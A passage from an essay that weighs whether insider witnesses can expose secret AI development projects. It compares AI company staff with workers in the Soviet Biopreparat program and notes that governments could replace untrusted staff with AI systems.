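There is some evidence against this second argument. According to Stanciuc, Coxon said that researchers at the leading companies see the danger clearly but carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. Biopreparat's staff were told much the same about the Americans, and most of them kept working. Still, more than a thousand AI employees signed a public letter in a single month, and nothing like that happened in the Soviet program even after the KGB had lost much of its power.

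### Why they may matter less

A government that hides an AI project will be able to study how companies lost control of their critics. It can recruit people who believe in the work, keep them from traveling, and replace those it trusts least with AI systems. As those systems improve, the government will need fewer people who could become witnesses. Waiting for a witness will also become more dangerous, because the project will get further before anyone talks.

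This argument is stronger than the one from motive because it does not depend on guessing what frightened people will do. But it applies mainly to closed states and to the future. In 2026 the leading companies still needed hundreds of skilled people, many of whom had friends at competing firms and could leave whenever they liked. MIRI's researchers do not know how long it will be before AI systems can do the research themselves, and give this uncertainty as one of their main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.
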